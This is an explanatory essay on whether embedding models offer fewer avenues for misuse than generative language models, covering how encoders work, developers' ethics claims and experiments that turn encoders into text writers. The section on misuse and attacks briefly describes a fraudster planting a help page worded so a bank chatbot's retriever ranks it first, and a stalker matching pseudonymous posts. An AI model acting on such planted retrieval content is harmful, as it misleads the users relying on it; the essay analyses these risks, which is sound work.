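# Do embedding models pose fewer misuse risks than generative language models?

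## What is an embedding model, and what counts as misusing one?

An embedding model, also called a text encoder, turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding or vector. A good model gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so a computer can compare what two texts are about by doing arithmetic on their embeddings. Search engines, recommendation systems and many chatbots use embedding models.

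A generative language model, or generator, also takes in text, but it outputs more text. ChatGPT and Claude run on generators. Public debate about AI misuse has mostly concerned generators, and some developers of embedding models have suggested that their models give a malicious person fewer ways to do harm. To judge that suggestion, readers need to know how both kinds of model work, because the two have more in common than one would expect from their outputs. Readers also need a definition of misuse that doesn't include every way a model can go wrong.

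### From text to vector

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes each step inside a small embedding model that Google released in October 2026. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 512 numbers. At this point the word "bank" has the same numbers whether the text is about rivers or loans.

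The lists then pass through 24 transformer layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens' lists, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "mortgage". There is still one list per token, so a long text has far more numbers than a short one. In the next step, pooling, the model averages all the lists, position by position, into one list of 512 numbers. A final calculation expands this list to 768 numbers, whether the text is a five-word question or a five-page memo, and rescales it so that the vector has length 1.

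Averaging is only one way to pool. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes pooling more generally as a weighted sum of each token's list of numbers. Some models put all the weight on a special first token. Others put it all on the last token, which makes sense when each token can draw only on the tokens before it, because only the last token then has access to the whole text.

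To compare two embeddings, most systems calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Scores run from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Take three invented embeddings of three numbers each:

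| Text | Embedding | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I reset my password?" | (2, 1, 2) | 3 |
| "I can't log in to my account" | (2, 2, 1) | 3 |
| "Simmer the soup for an hour" | (−2, 2, 1) | 3 |

For the password question and the login complaint, the top line is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the bottom line is 3 × 3 = 9, so the cosine is about 0.89. For the password question and the soup text, the top line is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. A search system that stored the login complaint and the soup text would return the login complaint for the password question, although the two share hardly any words.

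Similarity scores capture meaning only roughly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 common embedding models on pairs of physical measurements and found that closer quantities often didn't get closer vectors. In the two models it examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". For 19 of the 24 models, the similarity score for two numbers tracked their spelling more than their size. A high cosine similarity is therefore decent evidence that two texts share a topic, but rather poor evidence that they agree on a quantity.

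### What a generator does instead

A generator also starts with tokens, a lookup table and transformer layers, but where an embedding model pools, a generator calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives the example "I love the food here. It's amazing! I'm", after which words such as "happy", "glad" and "satisfied" are likely. Suppose the model gives "happy" a probability of 0.4 and "glad" 0.2, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this hundreds of times for a one-page letter.

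A single pass through either kind of model outputs numbers. A generative model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a short loop around the model turns these into text. An embedding model outputs coordinates, which no equally simple loop can turn into sentences.

### Two ways to train

Most older embedding models began as masked language models. The best known is BERT, which Google published in 2018, and ModernBERT is a recent successor. During training, some of the tokens in a text are hidden, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Xiao and Zhu's example is "The early bird catches the worm" with "early" and "worm" hidden. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives to the two missing words. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Developers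 usually then discard the layer that predicts the missing tokens and keep the rest as an encoder. Someone who keeps that layer can get the model to write, though not well.

Filling in blanks does not by itself produce embeddings that work well with the cosine, so developers add contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a headline and its article, and adjust the model until the partners' vectors lie close together and those of unrelated texts lie apart. The usual quantity to minimise is

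$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(x,\,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity score, *x* a text, *y*⁺ its true partner and each *y*⁻ a text that doesn't belong with it. The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in score. With τ = 1, the password question as *x*, the login complaint as its partner and the soup as the only wrong answer, the fraction is 2.43 / (2.43 + 1), or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If training lowered the soup's score from 0 to −1, the loss would fall to 0.14. In practice the wrong answers are mostly the other texts in the same training batch, so developers prefer very large batches. Zhang and colleagues cite E5, a widely used family of embedding models, whose developers used batches of 32,768.

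### Generators turned into embedding models

Contrastive training works on generators too, and many leading embedding models are now converted generators. To make EmbeddingGemma 2, Google's engineers took a trained Gemma 4 generator, let every token draw on the words after it as well as before it, and added pooling. Schechter Vera and colleagues write that the result "builds directly on Gemma 4's extensive world knowledge". Google's larger commercial model, announced in March in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), derives from Gemini. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) started as Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1*, also from 2026, is a family of embedding models with a generator's architecture and up to 27 billion weights.

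Such cases are common among top-ranked models. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* reproduces the top ten of a standard multilingual ranking at the time of Harrier's release. Two of the ten are Harrier models, and the names of five others include the name of a generator family (Gemma, Llama, Qwen or Gemini).

Converting a generator into an embedding model also takes little computation. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) cut the last layers off four generators of roughly 4 to 8 billion weights and gave what remained 1,000 steps of contrastive training on a single graphics processor. Removing up to 30% of the layers barely affected embedding quality. For their best model, removing 80% lowered the benchmark score only from 64.9 to 59.8. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family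 of Romanian language models, converted two of its own generators without adding any new parts, and the contrastive training changed all of their weights.

Masked training already suits embedding, and embedding models converted from generators owe their lead mainly to the training they inherit. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models on the same data, one of each pair by masking and the other by next-token prediction, and the masked ones were better at classification and retrieval. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave both kinds full contrastive training. Among Japanese models with half a billion weights, the masked model scored 62.1 on average and its next-token counterpart 57.1. An existing generator of the same size, which had already trained on about a thousand times as much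 text, scored 62.8 after the same contrastive training. The amount of text alone doesn't explain the lead, since a generator trained on 100 billion tokens did about as well as another trained on 18 trillion.

The term "embedding model" therefore covers very different objects. One is a small masked model of BERT's generation, still in heavy use (Weller and colleagues count 90 million downloads of the basic BERT in March 2025). Another is a network with 27 billion weights that differs from a generator only in its last step. An argument about misuse that holds for the first may not hold for the second. Anyone who has a generator's weights can also turn it into a good embedding model with a short training run.

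### What people use embeddings for

An embedding is of little use without a collection to search or another program that takes it as input. In search, the embedding model acts as a retriever. It embeds every passage in a collection ahead of time, embeds the query when it arrives, and ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. For classification, a developer trains a small model to sort embeddings into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Clustering groups texts whose vectors are close together, with no categories fixed in advance. Google's developer documentation page *Gemini Embedding 2 model* also lists recommendation, where a shop or video site looks for items close to the ones a customer already liked.

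Retrieval-augmented generation combines the two kinds of model. A retriever finds passages relevant to a user's question, the software adds them to a generator's input, and the generator uses them to write an answer. This lets a chatbot answer from a company's files or last week's news without retraining. If such a system helps someone do harm, blame is harder to assign, because the retriever may have found the facts that the generator used in its answer.

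### Misuse, attack and accident

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm. For example, a stalker misuses an embedding model if he runs it over thousands of forum posts to find the ones his former partner wrote under a pseudonym. The model works as designed, and the harm falls on a third person.

An attack targets the system that contains the model, or the system's owner and users. Suppose a fraudster learns that a bank's chatbot answers from a searchable set of help pages, and plants a page with a false telephone number, worded so that the retriever ranks it first. The fraudster has abused the bank's system but may never have run an embedding model, while the bank ran one and meant no harm. Breaking into a store of embeddings to recover the private texts behind them is also an attack, at least when the store belongs to someone else.

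An embedding model can cause harm without anyone intending it. For example, one that places "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he" can skew a recruiter's search of CVs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws part of this distinction by sorting the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* describes the first as cases where someone "intentionally uses AI to cause harm". Attacks on AI systems have no separate category, and they are easy to miscount as misuse. A demonstration that planted text can manipulate a retriever's results shows a risk to whoever runs the retriever, not a new way for a malicious user to cause harm with an embedding model. The same applies to generators, which are also vulnerable to planted text.

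### Weights, API or stored vectors

What someone can do with an embedding model also depends on which parts of it they can access. Microsoft publishes Harrier's weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on a private machine without monitoring, retrain it, or attach new parts to it. Microsoft cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

Google offers Gemini Embedding 2 through an API, a connection over which customers send in content and get back a vector of 128 to 3,072 numbers for each input. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026) dates its general release to April. Customers never hold the model's weights, so Google can limit their use or close their accounts. But it would probably find abuse harder to spot than a chatbot operator does. A chatbot's user has to ask for something, and the request often reveals the purpose. A customer who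 wants embeddings sends only the texts, so Google would see the same ten thousand forum posts whether a stalker or a sociologist sent them.

Some people have neither the model's weights nor an API account, only stored vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no text attached. They might, for example, get the embeddings from a company's search system through a leak or a careless contractor. The risk that these numbers reveal information comes from the stored data as much as from the model, and a company can face it even if it never gives outsiders access to its model.

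## Who says embedding models offer fewer avenues for misuse, and why?

Thennal D K and colleagues state the claim most plainly. In October 2024, they showed how to make embedding models with less computing power by cutting the last layers off generative language models. Their paper ends with four sentences on ethics. They write that their method runs on consumer graphics cards, which opens it to more practitioners and academics and also lowers the bar for "malicious actors to train and host embedding models". But they conclude that "embedding models in general have significantly fewer avenues for malicious behaviour" than generative models do.

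There are numbers behind the concession. The method offers two places to cut each generator, and the deeper cut leaves between 16% and 36% of the weights. Training one of these small models took at most 23.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which just fits on a high-end gaming card, and on average less than an hour on a data-centre processor. (Good embedding models were already free to download, so the method itself may have added little to anyone's power to do harm.)

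The claim that embedding models offer fewer avenues for misuse has no similar support. Thennal D K and colleagues don't list the avenues for either kind of model, cite anyone who has, or report a test. This is an aside in a paper about compression, so it shouldn't be read as a research finding. It also doesn't answer the concession about a lower bar, which lets more people run an embedding model even if each of them can do fewer harmful things with it.

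The experiments by Thennal D K and colleagues suggest a better reason than any in their ethics section. Their deeper cut to Llama 3 8B, a generative model from Meta, keeps 5 of its 32 layers. They think a generator's final layers mostly convert its internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token. If so, removing those layers takes away much of what the model needs to write. But this reason would apply only to embedding models made by removing layers, and their claim is about embedding models in general.

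### Arguments from masked models

Warner, Chaffin and colleagues introduced ModernBERT in the December 2024 paper *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. They argue that it is considerably less likely to produce harmful content of any kind because it "has not been trained to and therefore cannot generate longer sequences of text". They acknowledge that a model trained to fill in hidden tokens can still generate some text, by suggesting a token for each gap, and that the result could be harmful.

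The "therefore" in that sentence is too strong, because a model can have abilities that nobody trained it for. The conclusion is also limited to harmful text. Warner and colleagues built ModernBERT mainly for retrieval and classification, but their list of limitations includes only biased representations and similar concerns, not the use of the model to search or classify with harmful intent.

An older argument concerns privacy. Barry, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *gaBERT*, released a masked model of Irish trained on about 161 million words. They noted that generators, especially large ones, may be vulnerable to training-data extraction, in which someone gets a model to repeat passages from the text it learned from. Since gaBERT is small and fills gaps instead of continuing a text, they wrote that its design "may help mitigate this potential vulnerability". Extraction is an avenue for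 misuse because someone could use it to get a stranger's phone number and harass her. But Barry and colleagues didn't test whether gaBERT prevents it. Their argument also relies on both small size and masked training, and the part about size doesn't apply to an embedding model with 27 billion weights.

Barry and colleagues warned that gaBERT might produce unsuitable output when someone uses it to generate text, because part of its training text came from the web, and they attached a caution to the released model. In one of their tests, they hid a single pronoun in each of 100 Irish passages, and gaBERT's guess fitted the context in 83 of them. Filling in one pronoun is far from writing a whole text, but the result shows why they took the possibility seriously.

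### What other developers write about misuse

The closest more recent claim is in Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card*, published in 2025 for the predecessor of EmbeddingGemma 2. Under the heading of malicious misuse, Google DeepMind writes that "technical limitations", along with education for developers and users, can help mitigate malicious applications of embeddings. It specifies neither the limitations nor the applications. It may mean that the model cannot generate text, which is ModernBERT's argument, but it could equally mean that the model reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. The rest of the entry mentions only a way to report misuse and a policy on prohibited uses, which is little detail for a model that people downloaded about 2.6 million times in one month of 2026.

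Several papers from 2026 do not mention malicious use in their ethics sections. Okada and colleagues cover licences, harmful content and bias in web text, and their own use of AI assistants. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026), an analysis of the averaging step in embedding models, covers licences and the biases, personal information and offensive content that its datasets may contain. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) includes a request that people use the research "in an ethical and responsible manner", but the risks it lists are social bias and hallucination. Hallucination is the tendency of generators to produce fluent but false statements. Embedding models output vectors rather than text, so this risk seems to have been carried over from papers about generators.

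Some authors have had to answer the question directly in a checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which covers effects on society and safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. In *Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models*, Ziarko, Jiang and colleagues (2024) worked out how to get the best embedding model from a generative language model on a fixed computing budget. They answered that "we only see positive social impacts" because the work makes embedding models easier to obtain. On safeguards, they wrote that the paper poses no such risks.

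Thennal D K and colleagues, who published a very similar contribution in the same year, thought cheaper embedding models would help malicious people as well as everyone else, while Ziarko and colleagues saw only the benefit. Neither team offered evidence for its view.

Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) marked both questions "not applicable" in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, on the grounds that they propose only a method for choosing between embedding models. This answer is easier to defend, because the conference's guidance does not require papers on generic methods to consider every distant abuse. But the guidance also gives surveillance as an example of a harmful use, and software that sorts and matches large amounts of text is an obvious tool for surveillance.

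These answers are weak evidence that embedding models are safe. An author who marks a box "not applicable" has probably not looked for misuses, and few misuses will be found if few people look for them.

### Developers who listed harms or asked for limits

One company did look. Cohere's *Representation Benchmarks* is safety documentation for embedding models that Cohere, an AI company, offers through an API. It describes three malicious uses:

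- **Inferring identity.** Someone uses embeddings to classify the group identity or demographics of a text's author, or of a person mentioned in it.
- **Opaque classifiers.** Someone builds a text classifier whose decisions nobody can explain, in order to escape accountability for them. For example, a landlord who screens applicants' letters this way could tell the people he rejects, truthfully, that he doesn't know why.
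- **No human review.** Someone lets a classifier make decisions with real consequences for people and leaves humans out of the process.

Cohere says these are examples, not a complete list. It forbids all three and reserves the right to restrict a customer's access. Separately, it warns that ranking CVs with embeddings is dangerous because of known gender biases. That is a risk of accidental harm.

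None of the three uses on Cohere's list requires the model to generate text, so the list is the best available evidence against the idea that a model that doesn't generate text is harmless. The first two uses fit the definition of misuse well, but the third is borderline, because a bank that automates loan refusals to save money may be careless without being malicious.

OpenAI also asked for limits, but its reason was bias. In 2022 it presented a set of embedding models developed from its GPT generators, and it pointed to research showing that such models absorb discriminatory associations from their training text. OpenAI held that it is important to restrict and monitor how people use the models until there are robust ways to measure these biases. It was most concerned about applications in which a biased embedding could affect who gets resources or opportunities. Bias of this kind usually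 does its harm by accident, so the warning is compatible with the claim that embedding models offer fewer avenues for malicious use, but not with the looser idea that they need little oversight.

### The argument in its strongest form

None of these developers sets out the full argument for "fewer avenues", but one can reconstruct it from a list OpenAI drew up in 2020, when it introduced the generator GPT-3. OpenAI reasoned that a powerful generator could help with any harmful activity that relies on producing text, such as misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting (inventing a story to get information or access from someone). Many of these schemes need people who can write well enough, and a good generator removes that need.

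With this list as a starting point, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many of the known ways to misuse language models require the model to write.
2. Embedding models output numbers and do not write.
3. A model that does not write cannot serve a misuse that requires it to write.
4. Nearly every harmful thing that people can do with an embedding model, they can also do with a generator.
5. Therefore embedding models offer fewer avenues of misuse than generators.

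The premise that generators can do nearly everything embedding models can is missing from all the statements above, and the argument fails without it. Closing six avenues doesn't reduce the total if embedding models open seven others. Write *G* for the set of avenues that generators offer and *E* for the set that embedding models offer. Then

$$|E| < |G| \quad \text{exactly when} \quad |E \setminus G| < |G \setminus E|$$

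The left side of the second inequality is the number of avenues for misuse that only embedding models offer, and the right side is the number that only generators offer. Suppose OpenAI's six misuses and Cohere's three were the only ones. Anyone can ask a generator to guess an author's religion or sort job applicants, so the left side would be closer to zero and the right side would be six. The left side would be three only if generators could do nothing on Cohere's list.

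Generators are easy to convert into embedding models, which also supports the missing premise. If anyone can download a generator, anyone can also misuse it in the ways an embedding model can be misused, with little extra work.

The same premise avoids a problem with counting avenues, since the number depends on how finely one divides them. Phishing and pretexting overlap, and could count as one. Inferring someone's identity or demographics could count as five or six, with separate entries for religion, age, ethnicity and so on. With enough subdivision, Cohere's list becomes longer than OpenAI's. But if generators offer every avenue that embedding models offer, and others, then embedding models offer fewer however the avenues are divided. The claim is therefore much safer as a statement that one set contains the other than as a comparison of two totals.

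One weakness of the argument is its premise that embedding models do not write. This is true of their normal use, but experiments are needed to show what a determined person could get one to produce.

A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI's list consists of whole activities, and most of them involve finding information as well as writing. A fraudster with a million stolen emails, for example, could use an embedding model to pick out the ones about unpaid invoices, then write the phishing messages himself or have a generator write them. An embedding model's inability to write stops only people who have no generator and can't write the text themselves, and few such people exist.

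The word "known" also matters, because anyone who counted avenues for misuse of text encoders in 2024 would have to count again for newer embedding models, which accept much more than text. OpenAI drew up its list with a generator in mind, and Thennal D K and colleagues were writing about embedding models for text. Google's documentation page for its current model, *EmbeddingGemma*, describes a single vector space for text, images, audio and video, so a person can search a folder of photographs or recordings by typing a description.

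### The number of avenues and the amount of risk

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that embedding models offer fewer avenues for misuse. The number of avenues doesn't measure how often people use each one or how much harm results. Thennal D K and colleagues offered "fewer avenues" in reply to a worry about misuse, so it is easy to read as "less risk", but that is a separate claim and would need separate evidence.

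A model with fewer avenues for misuse can still cause more harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model has six avenues, each leading to 100 cases a year with a loss of $100 per case. The annual harm is $60,000. A second model has one avenue that leads to only ten cases a year, but each case costs the victim $10,000, so the annual harm is $100,000.

OpenAI's early generative models, for example, already had a long list of possible misuses when there was almost no known harm from them. In 2020 OpenAI treated risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, so it looked at what malicious people were doing as well as what they might do. It had been monitoring forums where people discuss fraud, malware and misinformation. After releasing GPT-2 in 2019, it found a good deal of talk about misuse, fewer experiments and no successful deployments.

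Part of OpenAI's explanation was the work that misuse requires. If a disinformation bot writes sensibly 99% of the time, somebody still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. The work required also depends on the type of model, and generators don't always require less. Suppose a stalker wants to compare every pair among 10,000 forum posts to find those that might share an author. With an embedding model, he runs the model 10,000 times, and the computer then calculates about 50 million cosines, which is quick arithmetic. If he asked a generator to judge each pair directly, he would have to run it about 50 million times, which takes far more computation. So even if generators could be misused in every way that embedding models can, embedding models could still be more dangerous for some of those misuses.

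The number of people with access also matters. Warner and colleagues note that in late 2024, more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were encoder-based retrieval models. Nearly all of those downloads were presumably innocent, but they mean that a great many people can use whatever avenues for misuse these models offer.

Misuse of embedding models may well be less severe than misuse of generative models. A generative model can give a fraudster a letter that is ready to send, while an embedding model can give him a ranked list of passages or a sorted set of accounts, which he still has to decide how to use.

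## Can an embedding model be made to write?

The argument for "fewer avenues" assumes that embedding models do not write. How true this is depends on the model's origin. A small encoder such as BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so generating text with it requires a way to write by filling gaps. An embedding model made from a generative model could originally write well, and the conversion may have either destroyed that ability or only made it inaccessible.

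### How a gap-filling model produces a sentence

A masked language model can write with no new parts. It needs only the word-prediction layer from its training and a short program that runs it several times. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, uses a simple version of this program:

1. Put a prompt in front of a row of masked positions, one for each token wanted.
2. Run the model once to get the most likely token for every masked position, along with its probability.
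3. Fix the tokens with the highest probabilities and leave the other positions masked.
4. Run the model again on the partly filled text, and repeat until no masks remain.

A cosine schedule sets how many tokens to fix in each pass. With *N* masked positions and *T* passes, the number still masked after pass *t* is

$$r_t = \text{round}\left[N\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)\right]$$

For 8 masked tokens and 4 passes, the cosines are 0.92, 0.71, 0.38 and 0. This leaves 7, 6, 3 and then 0 masks, so the program fixes 1, 1, 3 and 3 tokens. Here is an invented example in which the prompt asks when the library closes:

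| Pass | Tokens fixed | Text after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ___ library ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 2 | 1 | The library ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 3 | 3 | The library closes at ___ on ___ ___ |
| 4 | 3 | The library closes at six on Friday evenings |

The schedule starts slowly because the first predictions are the least reliable. In the first pass, the model predicts each token with none of its neighbours filled in, so fixing all eight at once could combine halves of two different answers. Later passes have more text to work from, but a fixed token never changes, so an early mistake stays in the sentence. The user also has to choose the length in advance because the program starts with a set number of blanks.

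Amador Díaz López credits the idea of generating text with an encoder to Wang and Cho, who showed in 2019 how to generate sentences with BERT by repeatedly masking one token and sampling a replacement. Clavié and colleagues later trained a version of ModernBERT to follow instructions, but its answers were only one token long.

Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, got longer text from the masked model DeBERTa without extra training. Microsoft released DeBERTa in 2020, and its largest version has 1.5 billion weights. Samuel's program works from left to right, as a generator does. It adds masks after the prompt, keeps the prediction for the first one, and repeats this for the next position. It leaves two spare masks before the marker that ends the text, because without them the model tends to finish the sentence too soon.

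Samuel compared DeBERTa with a version of GPT-3 of about the same size, giving each model one worked example per task. DeBERTa was worse at translation, averaging 13.8 against 18.8 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. It answered 14.3% of quiz questions from memory, against 26.5% for GPT-3. It did better on tests of language understanding, scoring 68.4 against 57.8.

Samuel's explanation for the quiz result is that a masked model can often find a fact in the surrounding words during training, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights. If so, models of this type are poor sources of information for someone planning harm, even when they write passable sentences. They also generate text slowly, since DeBERTa has to process the whole text again each time it adds a token, whereas a generator can reuse most of its earlier calculations.

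### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Amador Díaz López first tested the basic BERT model without changing its weights. The test hid tokens in 256 passages of 128 tokens each, and BERT filled them in over 16 passes. It restored 61.0% of the hidden tokens exactly when 15% were hidden, and 24.4% when 60% were hidden. With every token hidden, it restored 1.9% and its output was mostly repetition, so BERT can repair a damaged text but can't write one from nothing.

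People who want a model to write something usually give it a prompt, and writing from a prompt is easier than starting from nothing. Amador Díaz López tested whether frozen BERT could answer prompts, using 500 questions each from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects. The prompt contained the question and the possible answers, and BERT had to write out the right one. It scored 11.0% on ARC-Easy and 4.2% on MMLU, while random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

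On ARC-Easy, 71.4% of BERT's outputs matched none of the options clearly enough to count, and the scoring treated these as errors. Scores below chance therefore don't mean that BERT picked wrong answers more often than random guessing would.

Amador Díaz López then fine-tuned BERT on about 100,000 examples, using ordinary masked training with the masks placed in the answer. The ARC-Easy score rose to 28.2%, and only 8.8% of the outputs still failed to match an option. The MMLU score rose to 24.6%. Neither result is clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error on 500 questions is about four percentage points. BERT seems to have learned to give an answer in the required form without getting better at choosing the right one. Among the outputs that matched an option, the share that were correct fell from about 38% to 31%.

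Better encoders gave better results. RoBERTa-large, a model of BERT's type that was trained more thoroughly, scored 44.2% on ARC-Easy and 33.8% on MMLU after the same fine-tuning. BERT-large, which has about as many weights, scored only 30.4% on ARC-Easy, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of how well a model writes open-ended text, so the paper also includes two writing tasks. One was to reword a question. The overlap between BERT's version and a human one, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.101 before fine-tuning to 0.583 after. The other was to write a question from a given text, where the overlap rose from 0.072 to 0.327. Both results are close to published ones for DiffusionBERT, a version of BERT that its developers trained specifically to generate text. Rewording could help a spammer who wants hundreds of versions of one message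 to get past a filter. But the fine-tuned BERT reworded single questions, which doesn't show that it could compose the message.

These experiments all started from masked language models, not finished embedding models. Contrastive training changes the weights, and a finished embedding model usually lacks the word-prediction layer. The closest evidence comes from a RoBERTa-large that had been adapted to a reading-comprehension test and had lost its standard word-prediction layer. When Amador Díaz López attached the layer from the original RoBERTa-large, the model scored 0.4% on ARC-Easy. After fine-tuning, it scored 41.8%, nearly as high as the ordinary RoBERTa-large. An embedding model might recover in the same way, but Amador Díaz López didn't test one.

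### ModernBERT as a chatbot

Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) most directly tested the claim that ModernBERT cannot generate longer text. They used *dLLM*, their software tools for training models that write by filling in masks, to turn both sizes of ModernBERT into chatbots without changing the architecture.

Zhou and colleagues trained ModernBERT on two public collections of instructions and responses. For each example, the software masked a random share of the response, from almost none to all of it, and the model learned to restore the missing tokens. This trained ModernBERT to start from an empty response, which its original training had not done. The training made ten passes through the data on eight Nvidia A100s, data-centre graphics processors introduced in 2020.

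They compared the results with GPT-2, OpenAI's generator from 2019, and Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small generator that Alibaba released in 2024. The table also includes Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a newer generator of similar size. All scores are percentages. The figures for the Qwen models come from their developers, so small differences may reflect how each team ran the tests.

| Model | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | Academic and professional questions (MMLU) | Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) |
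|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base-chat | 3.6 | 21.1 | 26.2 | 34.5 |
| ModernBERT-large-chat | 9.3 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 22.9 | 31.1 |
| GPT-2-medium | 2.1 | 17.8 | 22.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 11.3 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 22.0 | 18.3 | 39.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 59.6 | 41.5 | 52.8 | 47.4 |

The larger ModernBERT chatbot beats both GPT-2 models on all four of these tests, although GPT-2-medium does better on two others that Zhou and colleagues ran. The ModernBERT chatbot also beats both versions of Qwen1.5-0.5B on the reasoning tasks. Turning ModernBERT into a chatbot therefore takes only a training run on hardware that a small company or a university group can rent. Anyone content with this result can skip the training, because Zhou and colleagues published the weights of both chatbots.

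By the standards of 2026, however, these are weak writers. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the larger chatbot gets 29.6% and Qwen3-0.6B-Base gets 52.8%. A fraudster looking for a free model to write his letters would do much better with a small Qwen. The comparison with GPT-2 is also a little reassuring, given that OpenAI's monitoring turned up no successful misuse of that model. (None of the tests in the table measures how persuasive a letter is, so they are only a rough guide to what the chatbots could do for him.)

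Today's encoders probably write poorly more because of their size and training than because of masking itself. Zhou and colleagues point to LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion weights that was trained from scratch to write and performs about as well as Llama 3 8B. A much larger encoder with broader training might need only a similar training run to write well. For such an encoder, the argument that a masked model is safe because it can't write would be weaker than it is for ModernBERT.

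### What is left of a generator after conversion

Models such as Harrier and EmbeddingGemma 2 have a generator's architecture. An embedding model made from a generator may retain much of what the generator learned from its training text. The conversion usually removes the output head, the last part of the generator. The head turns the final list of numbers for a token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and without it the model has no direct way to choose a word.

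Reattaching the head is easy but doesn't restore the model's ability to write. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) used Mistral 7B, a generator with 7 billion weights. They trained one copy solely to produce embeddings, then put the original head back. This copy scored 23.5% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing, and 1.0% on school maths problems. A copy trained solely to generate text scored 57.5% on MMLU and 52.0% on the maths problems. Contrastive training had changed the head's inputs so much that the head could no longer turn them into sensible text.

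Some connection to words survives. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) passed embeddings from converted generators through the original models' output layers and found that the highest-scoring tokens were closely related to the input text. For an email about an unpaid invoice, one might get "invoice" and "payment". This is a list of keywords, though, and a person who has the email already knows what it is about. (Separate decoders that rebuild whole texts from stored vectors are a different matter, which a later section covers.)

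Further training can restore an embedding model's ability to write, at least in part. In *Reasoning Quality Matters*, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an embedding model with 4 billion weights, to write a short elaboration of each query or document before embedding it, since the added text can improve search. Before fine-tuning, three language models acting as judges classed about 99.9% of its outputs as degenerate, meaning empty, unreadable or stuck in a loop. After fine-tuning, they classed between 2.8% and 3.9% as degenerate.

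The fine-tuning used about 3.6 million examples and took 24 hours on 32 graphics processors. Someone who cared only about writing might manage with less, because Gong and colleagues also had to preserve embedding quality. But the restored model wrote only short texts for retrieval, and the judges checked for breakdowns such as endless repetition, not for the ability to write a convincing letter or answer a difficult question. The example texts also came from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger generator, so anyone who copied this method would already have a model that writes much better than the restored one.

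### Models with missing layers

Restoring a model's ability to write should be harder when the developer has removed layers as well as the head. Thennal D K and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gromov and colleagues, in which the performance of generators dropped sharply after about 45% to 55% of the layers were removed from Llama models, 35% from Mistral, 25% from Phi and 20% from Qwen. In their deeper cuts, Thennal D K and colleagues removed at least 64% of the layers, which is more than any of these thresholds.

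The lighter cuts removed between 11% and 31% of the layers, which is below the threshold for each model family. But they still removed the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues found especially important to a generator's performance.

Fine-tuning seems to repair this damage only partly. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed layers from generators and then retrained them on a single graphics processor. The models regained up to 90% of their original performance on classification but much less on tasks that required written reasoning. Some had lost basic skills such as arithmetic and closing brackets. Even full retraining on maths answers did not close the gap.

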